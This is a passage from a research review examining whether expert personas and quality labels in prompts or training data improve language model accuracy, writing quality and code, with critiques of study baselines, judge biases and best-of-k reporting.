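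Longer reasoning can't explain that ranking, so the named field affects the answer. But the experiment had no condition without a persona. Its baseline was neutral personas such as "person" and "average student", and calling a model an average student may lower its accuracy. Calling it a law expert may likewise make it do worse on a physics question than giving it no persona. The whole ranking could come from mismatched personas lowering accuracy.

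### Many roles, no reliable winner

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of ordinary roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, which they later revised to include models from 2024. They collected 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest mostly relationships such as friend or mother. They tried each role on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, in four wordings. Two addressed the model as the role ("You are a lawyer") and two told it that it was talking to someone in that role. The models came from four open-weight families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

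In a regression on the pooled results that adjusted for differences between models, no role did significantly better than the question alone. For each model, most roles had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost accuracy with more of the roles than the smaller models did. None of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

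Matching the role to the subject helped very little. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's field than with roles from other fields, a difference of about one answer in 250. The difference is statistically significant with this many observations. However, it compares two groups of personas, so it doesn't imply a gain over using no persona.

Zheng and colleagues then tested ways to pick a good role in advance. They used 70% of the questions to learn which roles worked and held back 20% for testing. One strategy chose the role with the best record, another chose the best role from the question's field, and a third matched the wording of the role to the wording of the question. They also trained small classifiers to predict either which roles would succeed or which field a question belonged to. One classifier identified the field correctly 78% of the time. Most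 of these strategies did barely better than choosing a role at random for each question, and for Qwen2.5 they did worse.

Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy significantly. Zheng and colleagues treat this as the upper limit of what personas could achieve, but it is best@k with k = 162, since a question counts as correct if any of the 162 roles produces the answer in the key. If a model usually misses a question, but each change of wording gives it an independent 5% chance of getting it right, at least one of 162 wordings would succeed 99.98% of the time, even if none of the roles helped. Real attempts with the same model are far from independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still inflates the limit.

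The identity in a prompt has an effect beyond the noise from rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all five of their datasets, which covered opinions as well as facts, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. However, a persona seldom helps in the same way across questions.

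The best evidence that experts sometimes help comes from Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*. They reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI models, and that several had no condition without a persona. Their own measure has that condition built in. If M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, then

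advantage of p on T = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Expert personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of 27 tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The tests covered nine open models and 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Tasks where the persona made no significant difference count as successes in these figures, because a model that already does its best should not need the prompt.

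Strict gains were less common. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving significantly on 10 of the 27 tasks (37%) and getting significantly worse on none. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such gain at most, so it is unlikely to explain most of the ten. With a narrow specialist persona, Gemma 2 27B lost accuracy on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it gained on.

The personas behind Llama's gains in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues can contain hints about the task, because another model wrote a new persona for each question after seeing it. The personas had three levels of specialization. A broad persona might be an expert in math, a focused one an expert in real analysis, and a narrow one an expert in the properties of the ceiling function. Mentioning the ceiling function could help a model by identifying a concept it needs to solve the problem. The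 focused personas, with which Llama improved most often, give a less specific hint.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried personas that should make no difference, such as a name or a favorite color. For each model and task they took the worst result among twelve names or six colors, and in some cases it was almost 30 points below the result without a persona. The worst of twelve results will usually be a little low by chance, but chance can't produce a 30-point drop even on the smallest task, which had 200 questions. If "Your favorite color is green" can lower a model's score that much, researchers should test many questions and several control prompts before crediting a gain of two or three points from "You are an expert" to expertise.

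Basil and colleagues (2025) tested six models on hard multiple-choice questions, using prompts with the wording "world-class expert." They also found no consistent gain from expert personas matched to the question's subject.

### Losses on MMLU

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that expert personas reduce accuracy on factual questions. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. These losses are too large to be due to chance, since sampling error on a test of this size is below half a point.

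They suggest that a persona may switch the model into following instructions, which makes it worse at recalling facts from its original training. No experiment in the paper tests this directly, but they report that models with more training on system prompts, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message, lost more accuracy. With matched experts, Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, fell from 59.8% to 58.4%, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. This trend fits their explanation, but it comes from only a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

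Another possible explanation is the scoring method. Hu and colleagues showed each model five worked examples and then compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, so the models never wrote an answer. A persona can shift those probabilities without affecting what the model would answer if it could write a sentence first.

Some of Llama's results look like such a shift. On the social science questions, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that consistently favored one letter could score like that without having lost any knowledge. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist persona, so for these questions they used a description of a highly capable, helpful assistant, which isn't an expert persona. They used the same description for MMLU's "other" category, where it lowered Llama's accuracy by only six points.

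Part of Llama's loss also comes from removing its default system prompt to make room for the persona. An empty system prompt alone lowered its accuracy to 64.0%. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, an empty system prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the persona itself must account for nearly all of the loss. A matched expert lowered Qwen's accuracy from 71.7% to 69.0%, while accuracy averaged 66.9% across all twelve personas in the study.

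Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in two small models trained on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Almost any persona raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science on MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers. Expert personas that matched the question's subject did little better than mismatched ones. Hu and colleagues infer that the extra text, rather than the expertise in it, led the models to reason more.

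This is plausible but not established. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, and the comparison didn't include a neutral passage of the same length, which a proper test would need. Kong and colleagues did check prompt length for GPT-3.5 and ruled it out as the source of their gains.

The same two reasoning models lost accuracy on MMLU. With matched experts, the one built on Llama fell from 53.1% to 50.5%, and the one built on Qwen fell from 52.6% to 34.4%. But the test reads off the first letter, which prevents these models from reasoning as they were trained to, so their MMLU scores are a poor guide to how a persona would affect them in ordinary use.

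### Gains reported in 2026

The most recent large study supports using expert roles. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Their prompts told the model that it was an expert in some role and should use its knowledge as that expert to think step by step. They compared the results with two baselines, the bare question and the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The role prompts beat the better baseline in about two thirds of the model-benchmark combinations.

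A success rate of two thirds is no evidence that roles help on average, because Khan and colleagues reported only the best of several role prompts. For each open model, they tried two roles in three positions (before the question, after it, or split around it) and reported only the best of the six. If roles were useless and the six role prompts and two baselines differed only by luck, a role prompt would still score highest 75% of the time. For some of the OpenAI models they tried all eight of their roles, which makes it even more likely that a role prompt would score highest by luck. The prompts surely do differ by more than luck, but reporting only the best role prompt still favors roles. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they caution readers against making much of small gains.

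Their largest gain is 44 points, for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. The gain is too large to be luck, but it probably wasn't caused by expertise. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. The model solved 85% of the grade-school math problems in another benchmark with the same step-by-step prompt, so it should do far better than guessing on AQuA. The scoring software looked for the first piece of text in the response that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. It seems likely that the software often picked up the wrong letter, and that the role prompt made the model state its answer in a form the software could read. The same model scored 23.7% on a four-option reading test without a role, and above 70% with one.

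Accuracy with unsuitable roles suggests the same problem. With the poet role, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 3.9% on AQuA, far below guessing, so most of its responses can't have contained a readable answer. GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.7% with its best suitable role to 20.1% with the poet role. But it scored 79.5% with the politician role, slightly higher than with the best suitable role in the same step-by-step format. GPT-4.1-nano also scored slightly higher with the politician role in that format, at 78.7% compared with 78.0%.

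A smaller experiment in the paper, on six of the models, is more favorable to personas. Khan and colleagues left out the step-by-step wording and compared the role prompt with the bare question. With the role prompt, accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions rose on all six models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, but accuracy on OpenBookQA, which tests common sense and elementary science, fell on four of them. They again chose the best role and position for each model, so the true gain on TriviaQA is probably smaller, though it may not be zero.

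### Why a novice hurts more than an expert helps

In the same paper, Khan and colleagues compared high and low cues by taking their best prompt for each of six models on three benchmarks and changing only the word "expert". They either deleted it, leaving just the role, or replaced it with "top" or "amateur". Accuracy usually fell whichever change they made, partly because they had picked the prompts for how well they worked with "expert". The three altered versions had no such advantage, so it is fairer to compare them with each other.

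"Top" did better than the plain role in 8 of the 18 cases and worse in 10, about what chance would produce. "Amateur" did worse than the plain role in 17 of the 18, though typically by only a little over 1%.

The same asymmetry is larger in Kong and colleagues' results. Their farmer prompt is a good baseline because it had the same format as the others but no bearing on mathematics. Compared with that baseline, the mathematician prompt raised accuracy by 0.4 points on AQuA and 0.1 on SVAMP, while the math rookie prompt lowered it by 14.5 and 9.3. Basil and colleagues likewise found that personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a young child, often lowered accuracy.

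Cues that suggest low ability can have very large effects when the model writes freely. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe car models as people of various ages would, removed the cars' names, and used an image-recognition program to match the descriptions to photographs. The program identified 54.9% of the cars from descriptions written as a 20-year-old, but only about 4% from those written as a two-year-old, because the two-year-old's descriptions of different cars were nearly alike.

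The asymmetry isn't universal. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned models personas with education levels from "uneducated" to graduate level and tested whether accuracy rose with education. It sometimes did, but on many tasks the effect was inconsistent or negligible.

One explanation is that the fifth premise fails because post-training has already made the model answer as an expert would, so a persona can only lower its accuracy. If so, expert personas should help a base model more than its post-trained version, but none of these studies compares the two. Llama 3.1's gains on 10 of 27 tasks count against this explanation unless they came from hints in the personas, since a model already doing its best would have had nothing to gain.

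Another possibility is that the word "expert" carries no information about quality while "beginner" does, since people have little reason to call themselves beginners unless they are. In the invented mixture of authors used earlier, the overall success rate was 36%. Suppose all three groups call themselves experts equally often, while 20% of novices, 2% of competent authors and no experts call themselves beginners. A model that learned these habits perfectly would still succeed 36% of the time after "expert", but only 21% after "beginner". If this explanation is right, the asymmetry comes from the training text, and a more reliable signal of expertise would still help.

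The remaining explanation is that the model is following instructions. Telling a model that it is a careless student is close to asking for careless mistakes, and post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A request can make a model do worse than its best, but not better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count it as correct behavior when a model performs worse as an uneducated person, because the user specified that persona. The two-year-old's car descriptions are clearly a case of this, since ChatGPT could still describe the cars properly but was asked to write as a two-year-old.

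One detail in Kong and colleagues' results also suggests play-acting. On the easy arithmetic of SVAMP, the careless student scored 68.7% and the math rookie 72.9%. On the harder algebra of AQuA, the careless student did better, with 51.6% against the rookie's 45.3%. Real people would probably differ in the same way, since ignorance does more harm than carelessness on hard problems but less on easy ones. This is only one model and two personas, but a general disruption of the model's reasoning would not obviously produce this pattern. A model that had learned how rookies and careless students write could also produce it, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model was obeying the prompt or imitating its training text.

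An additional instruction could help separate these explanations. Given the prompt "You are a math rookie, but give the correct answer", an obedient model should recover most of its accuracy. A base model that treats "rookie" as evidence about the author should recover less, because rookies also try to give the correct answer. For a post-trained model, obedience together with an already expert default seems the most natural reading of the results so far. It explains why "top" has no effect and "amateur" lowers accuracy, without assuming anything about how often experts boast in the training data.

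### Superlatives and newer models

None of these studies tried a "superhuman" or "genius" persona. The closest wordings were a "top" role (Khan and colleagues), a "world-class expert" (Basil and colleagues) and an excellent teacher who "always" teaches problems correctly (Kong and colleagues). Only Khan and colleagues compared a superlative with a plain role while changing nothing else, and the superlative made no consistent difference. Stronger words may have an effect that "top" doesn't, but nobody has shown one on questions with checkable answers.

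The models in these studies are also old for this field, and none is a frontier model released in 2026. Kong and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Most of the open models date from 2024, and the newest models Khan and colleagues tested were from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025.

Khan and colleagues also did not include models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. They argue that role prompts remain useful as a cheap substitute for such models, and they list the effect of roles on these models as an open question. Expert roles may help them less, because the large early gains came where a role got GPT-3.5 to write out steps it would otherwise have skipped, and a model that always reasons at length has no such steps to add. The harm from novice personas may last longer than those gains, since a more capable model should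 be at least as able to play a beginner.

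## Expert personas on open-ended writing and advice

A request for an email draft or for advice about chest pain has no answer key, so researchers have to rely on people or other language models to rate the answers. Expert personas often do better on such tests than on multiple-choice questions. Part of the improvement comes from judges' preference for long, neatly formatted answers, and it is hard to say how much would remain without it.

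### Scoring without an answer key

The most direct way to compare two prompts is to show a human rater the answers they produce to the same question, without revealing which prompt produced each, and ask which answer is better. Qualified raters are expensive, so most studies use a model judge, a language model that reads the question and evaluates the answers. The judge may rate each answer separately, often from 1 to 10, or compare two answers side by side. A rubric splits quality into parts such as accuracy and clarity, and a checklist uses yes-or-no questions about what the answer contains instead of an overall impression. Hu and colleagues, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human judges more than 80% of the time.

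Model judges tend to favor longer answers. When Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B rate its own answers one at a time, it gave the answer written with a math persona the higher rating in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, graded Mistral's answers to a separate set of math questions, the same persona lowered the average score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral's ratings had reflected the persona's wordy, step-by-step format rather than correct mathematics.

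They then switched to side-by-side comparisons, ran each one twice with the order of the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This removes any preference for whichever answer comes first. It can't by itself remove a preference for longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length.

Formatting also affects the verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human raters, who saw only 30 pairs, chose the formatted version 57% of the time. These biases vary between tasks. On questions about polymer design, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and its score.

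### ExpertPrompting

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did the most to popularize detailed expert descriptions, and its main result relies on a language model as the judge. Xu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent a different expert for every instruction. They showed it three example instructions, each with a description of the ideal person to answer it, and had it write a description for a new instruction. They then put that description in front of the instruction and asked GPT-3.5 to answer. They deleted phrases like "As a physicist" from the start of answers.

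They did this for 52,000 instructions and sampled 500 of them for evaluation. GPT-4 was given the expert answer and the plain answer in random order and scored both from 1 to 10. It scored the expert answer higher in 48.5% of cases and the plain answer higher in 23%.

The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108. The judging prompt for GPT-4 included "level of details" as a criterion, so the extra length could have helped the expert answers even with an unbiased judge. When GPT-3.5 was given a fixed one-sentence prompt to imagine being an expert in the field, its answers averaged 109 words, so the added length came from the long, tailored description rather than from the claim of expertise alone.

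Those descriptions also contained task information. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the invented physicist was described as understanding "electromagnetic forces and strong and weak nuclear forces". The expert answer ended with a sentence on the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which were absent from the plain answer. GPT-3.5 had in effect written an outline before answering. That may be useful, but asking for an outline without any expert might work just as well.

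*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested ExpertPrompting on reasoning benchmarks and found an average improvement of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = .21). This is evidence against the idea that the method makes models more capable in general. The test isn't a direct replication because it measured accuracy, while the original study measured which answers GPT-4 preferred.

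### Gains and losses on MT-Bench

Hu and colleagues used the ExpertPrompting template to write a persona for each of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Qwen3-32B graded the answers from 1 to 10. In their main comparison, scores rose in Writing, Roleplay, Reasoning (+0.40), STEM (+0.60) and Extraction (+0.65), which involves pulling specified facts out of a text. Scores fell in Coding (−0.65), Humanities (−0.20) and Math (−0.10).

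Hu and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures. Three match their full results for Qwen2.5-7B, but those results show a smaller gain in Extraction and a much larger loss in Humanities. The changes below are for the three instruction-tuned models in the full results, when the matching expert persona replaces each model's usual prompt.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
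|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Math | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Average | −0.03 | +0.23 | −1.58 |

Qwen and Llama showed a similar pattern, while Mistral did worse in every category. With so few questions per category, many of the smaller changes could be noise. For example, Qwen's two coding scores have error margins of 0.58 and 1.0, so the 0.65 difference between them is weak evidence of a real change.

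The examples that Hu and colleagues give are clearer than the averages. In one, Qwen had to write a professional email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a quarterly financial report. Without the writing persona, Qwen asked for thoughts on the analysis and conclusions, and the draft scored 7. With the persona, it added a subject line, the sentence "I hope this email finds you well", and a numbered list of three things for the supervisor to comment on, and the draft scored 9.

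Another question was about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral correctly found that only one of the 36 outcomes is below 3, answered 35/36, and scored 9. With the math persona, whose longer versions describe a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every calculation, it counted nine outcomes below 3 and scored 1.5.

Hu and colleagues explain these results the same way they explain the MMLU losses. They argue that personas damage knowledge and logic from the original training but help with format and tone, which instruction tuning teaches. The email and dice examples fit this explanation well. The Reasoning category fits less well, because scores rose for both Qwen and Llama even though the paper lists reasoning without examples among the abilities that personas damage. Hu and colleagues credit the rise to better structure, but they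 could have given the same explanation if Math scores had risen.

The baseline is also a problem because the persona again replaced the default system prompt. When Hu and colleagues left the system prompt empty, Qwen's STEM score rose by 0.65 and its Writing score by 0.90, both more than with the expert personas. Removing the default prompt may therefore explain the gain in STEM with the personas, but it can't explain the gain in Reasoning, since that score fell by 0.80 when the prompt was empty.

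Matching the persona to the task didn't reliably help Qwen either. In five of the eight categories, the matching expert scored lower than the average of the study's twelve personas, which included a critic and a safety monitor.

### More depth, less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored six qualities of each answer separately, from 1 to 5, because a single score can hide changes that cancel out. They wrote 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers without being told which condition they came from.

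The baseline prompt assigned no role. The general expert condition added a short label such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The other two conditions used longer role prompts the researchers had prepared in advance, and differed in how software chose one for each question. Embedding retrieval turned the question and the role prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the role closest to the question. Hybrid retrieval used the same method to make a shortlist, and another language model, Gemini Flash, picked the most suitable role from it.

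| Quality | No role | General expert | Embedding retrieval | Hybrid retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.922 | 3.911 |
| Overall | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

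Overall scores were nearly the same, but every kind of role prompt increased depth and reduced clarity, and none improved accuracy. Choosing the role more carefully helped a little, since hybrid retrieval significantly outscored embedding retrieval overall, but the loss of clarity remained.

Part of this trade-off comes from the prompts' instructions. Xiao and colleagues designed the longer role prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so the answers predictably became harder to read. The short label, a purer quality cue, had smaller effects on depth (+0.19) and clarity (−0.18). It also slightly lowered safety, which only the longer prompts raised. The added caution in those answers probably came from the rest of the prompt rather than the job title.

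The results also depended on the type of question. Advisory questions ask what to do, for example about chest pain that has lasted three days and gets worse on the stairs. Conceptual questions ask for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Hybrid retrieval scored higher than the baseline on the 850 advisory questions (4.403 vs. 4.376) but lower on the 284 conceptual questions (4.319 vs. 4.435).

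Xiao and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A person with chest pain needs to know which symptoms are dangerous and when to get help, and a doctor's habit of covering these points makes the answer better. Someone asking about inflation wants to understand a mechanism, and extra caveats and terminology make that harder. However, the loss from roles on conceptual questions was about four times as large as the gain on advisory ones.

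Hybrid retrieval also outperformed the baseline in medicine and psychology, but did worse in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because medical and psychological questions more often ask for advice. If so, field and question type partly overlap. Questions like "How does a beta blocker lower blood pressure?" would help separate their effects, since they are medical but ask for an explanation.

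### Style or substance

These results suggest that an expert persona changes an answer's style without improving its content. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat while depth rose, and that answers grew longer under the retrieved roles. They link the gains in depth to a change in discourse style. They used no human raters, and a model judge biased toward professional vocabulary would produce the same results.

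Judges who reward structure and caution aren't necessarily biased, since both can be part of good advice. A list of warning signs is partly formatting, but it also informs the patient, and a doctor who left it out would have given worse advice. This argument seems right to me for some features and wrong for others. "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm" adds substance, while "as with any health concern, individual circumstances vary" mostly adds length.

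*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* provides the best evidence that personas change some of the substance of answers. Ji and colleagues took real requests in which users had assigned a chatbot a role, and made a second version of each with the role removed. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered both versions and then continued the conversation with a simulated user. A judge model wrote a checklist for each task based on the request without the role, then used it to score both sets of answers from 1 (no items passed) to 5 (all passed).

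Across four Qwen3.5 models, the role raised expert depth by 0.97 points, meaning the answers passed about 24% more of the checklist. The answers were also longer. Ji and colleagues found a gain of 0.46 in pairs of similar length, and a regression that adjusted for length gave 0.36. Greater length therefore accounts for half or more of the gain, but not all of it. Adjusting for length may remove too much, because an answer that covers more useful points needs more words.

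In one case, the task was to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and the prompts differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". The answer to the prompt without the phrase described a generic prediction pipeline. The other answer named a method for handling the small number of sepsis cases. Its content also differed, regardless of tone, because it warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

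With the expert role, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers showed no change in depth and became less complete as procedures. Three other judge models rescored 200 pairs of Qwen answers and all found more depth with the role, though Claude Opus 4.8 put the gain at only 0.05. The judges disagreed on whether the role made the answers more or less correct. Three human annotators agreed well with the original judge about which depth items an answer passed. This agreement shows that the items were clear, but not that passing them makes an answer more useful.

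Roles also made models worse at following simple rules. Ji and colleagues added rules to the prompts, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and checked compliance with software, so a judge's taste cannot explain the results. Roles lowered compliance by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. For example, when asked for a search pattern without using commas, one model returned just the pattern, but when given the role of an "analyst", it added an explanation that contained four commas.

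In medical triage, a persona can change a model's advice without making the model better at judging cases. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on deciding whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by around 10 points on primary-care cases. The medical roles also made the models choose emergency care more often overall. That alone would raise accuracy on emergency cases and lower it on primary-care cases, even if the models were no better at telling the two apart.

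Abdullahi and colleagues also had three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compare answers to patients' safety questions without seeing the personas. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical persona 77.5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the pairs of answers so that their model judges favored the medical persona in exactly half of them. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have preferred it 50% of the time across the whole set, yet the researchers take the 77.5% result as support for the judges. The clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning in triage cases.

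An experiment could separate style from substance by rewriting the answers. An editor would put the content of the plain answer into the expert's style, and the content of the expert answer into the plain style, without adding or dropping any claim or recommendation. Together with the originals, this gives four versions of each answer. If S(c, f) is the average score for content c in form f, then

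effect of content = ½ [S(expert, expert) − S(plain, expert)] + ½ [S(expert, plain) − S(plain, plain)]

Each bracket compares different content in the same style, so a judge's preference for headings or jargon largely cancels out. Comparing the same content in different styles gives the effect of style. None of these studies made these comparisons. Specialists would still have to check the claims, since a judge can mistake a confidently stated error for depth.

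For advice, measuring what readers would do is more informative. Researchers could give each version to people facing a described set of symptoms and ask whether they would stay home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. A version would score higher if its clear structure helped people decide, and lower if its jargon confused them. Researchers would have to include both urgent and harmless symptoms and report the results separately, because an answer that frightens every reader into calling an ambulance would score very well on the urgent cases alone.

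## Signals of code quality in prompts and training data

Code is a good subject for testing quality cues because software can measure much of what people want from a program. A test suite checks whether the program gives the right outputs, a timer measures how long it takes to run, and a style checker counts violations of a written standard. A long answer or a confident tone doesn't affect these measurements. The same tools can label millions of training examples, so developers can decide what a cue means before a model learns it.

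In some experiments, researchers trained a model on code labelled for quality and then included the best label in the prompt. In others, they gave an already trained model a hint in an ordinary prompt, such as a comment describing the solution as correct, or buggy code. Prompting with the best label has usually improved the property that the labels measure, sometimes by a lot, but it can make other properties worse. Comments describing the code as good have had much less predictable effects.

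### Correct and incorrect submissions in AlphaCode

DeepMind built AlphaCode to solve programming-contest problems. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained it on code from GitHub and then on 13,328 contest problems and programs people had submitted as solutions. About 36% of those programs were correct. Training the model to imitate all of them would teach it to write incorrect programs, but discarding the incorrect ones would remove nearly two thirds of the data.

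Li and colleagues kept both correct and incorrect programs in the training data and added a line above each problem description that read either "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". When they used the model after training, the line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION". They also trained the model to predict from its internal state whether a program was correct, but did not use these predictions after training.

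For each new problem, the model wrote a large number of programs. Software discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which was about 99% of them, and submitted at most ten of the rest. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the hidden tests. These are the results for a model with one billion parameters, before and after Li and colleagues added the labels and the prediction task:

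| Programs written per problem | Solved without labels | Solved with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The solve rate rose by more than half with 1,000 programs per problem, but by less than one percentage point with 100,000 or more, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Writing many programs and discarding the failures has much the same effect as asking for correct ones, so the label helps less as the number of programs grows. The labels and the prediction task were added together, so it's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels.

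The "CORRECT SOLUTION" label couldn't make up for the model's lack of ability. About half of the human submissions to the problems in this test were correct. A model that imitated human programmers perfectly and had learned what the label meant would write only correct programs, but only 0.6% of the one-billion-parameter model's programs passed even the example tests.

Li and colleagues also changed the line after training and sampled from the same model, which is a cleaner test of the cue. With "INCORRECT SOLUTION", the model solved fewer problems under the limit of ten submissions, but the share of problems for which it wrote at least one correct program didn't fall. Li and colleagues suggest the model was writing more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones.

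That would fit what the label meant in the training data. Contestants usually run the examples before submitting, so a typical wrong submission is nearly correct, and its author thought it was right. A model that had learned this would respond to "INCORRECT SOLUTION" with plausible programs that fail on unusual inputs.

Removing the line lowered both measures, but not significantly. The line was always there in training, so a prompt without it isn't quite a neutral baseline. Still, if the model does nearly as well without the line, much of the benefit in the table may come from what the model learned in training rather than from the request for a correct solution.

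AlphaCode's input also included a rating between 800 and 3500, which measured the difficulty of the problem rather than the skill of the programmer. The results give little sign that the rating also worked as a cue for skill, though it could have, since hard problems probably attract strong contestants. Contestants don't see the rating during a contest, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values. The model generally solved more problems with easy ratings than with hard ones, and a random rating for each program did about as well as any fixed value. Hard ratings did relatively better on hard problems and reduced performance most on easy ones, as expected if the model was matching the type of solution to the type of problem.

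Easy ratings may also have helped less than they appeared to. Li and colleagues warn that easy ratings could lead to inefficient programs, and many inefficient programs passed the tests in their dataset. When they checked accepted solutions to 50 problems by hand, 46% were wrong or too slow.

The input also named types of algorithm, such as "number theory" or "brute force". These tags describe the task rather than code quality, but they show how a label can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. With the true tags, the one-billion-parameter model solved 13.3% of problems when it generated 1,024 programs for each. It solved 13.5% when every program got new random tags, and 11.9% when all the programs for a problem shared one random set. Changing the tags helped by making the programs more varied. Any study that samples many outputs and keeps the best one has to rule out this effect before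 attributing an improvement to a label's content.

### Style labels from the start of training

Li and colleagues added their labels to a model that had already learned to program. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels from the beginning of training. One of its tasks was to write Python code that follows PEP8, Python's official style guide, which covers things such as indentation, spacing and line length.

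*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, describes small models, with 124 million parameters, trained on 1.5 million Python files. A style checker counted the violations on each line, and the line got a "good" marker if it had few enough violations for its length and a "bad" marker otherwise. When generating code, the models could write "good" before each new line but were prevented from producing the "bad" marker.

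The labels reduced style violations compared with ordinary training, but filtering reduced them further. To train the filtered model, Korbak and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring files and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. However, the filtered model's predictions were further from those of Codex, a much larger OpenAI code model that they used as a rough standard of general ability. The labels offered a reasonable compromise between these two measures.

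Training with labels did less well when Korbak and colleagues tested whether the programs worked, using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. Ordinary training beat it and every other method that used style scores, though the filtered model matched ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The paper's abstract says that training with labels maintains the performance of ordinary training, which is true of the paper's language tests but not of HumanEval.

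Style labels made the models' code less correct. They could have improved correctness if tidy code in the training data tended to come from careful programmers, because a request for tidy code would then partly be a request for careful work. If that link existed, it was too weak to offset the labels' negative effect. A larger model might have lost less correctness, since these models had limited ability to begin with.

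Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each line or sentence worked substantially better than giving a whole document one label. This may be because a single label at the top of a long file has less effect on text further down, or because quality varies within most files.

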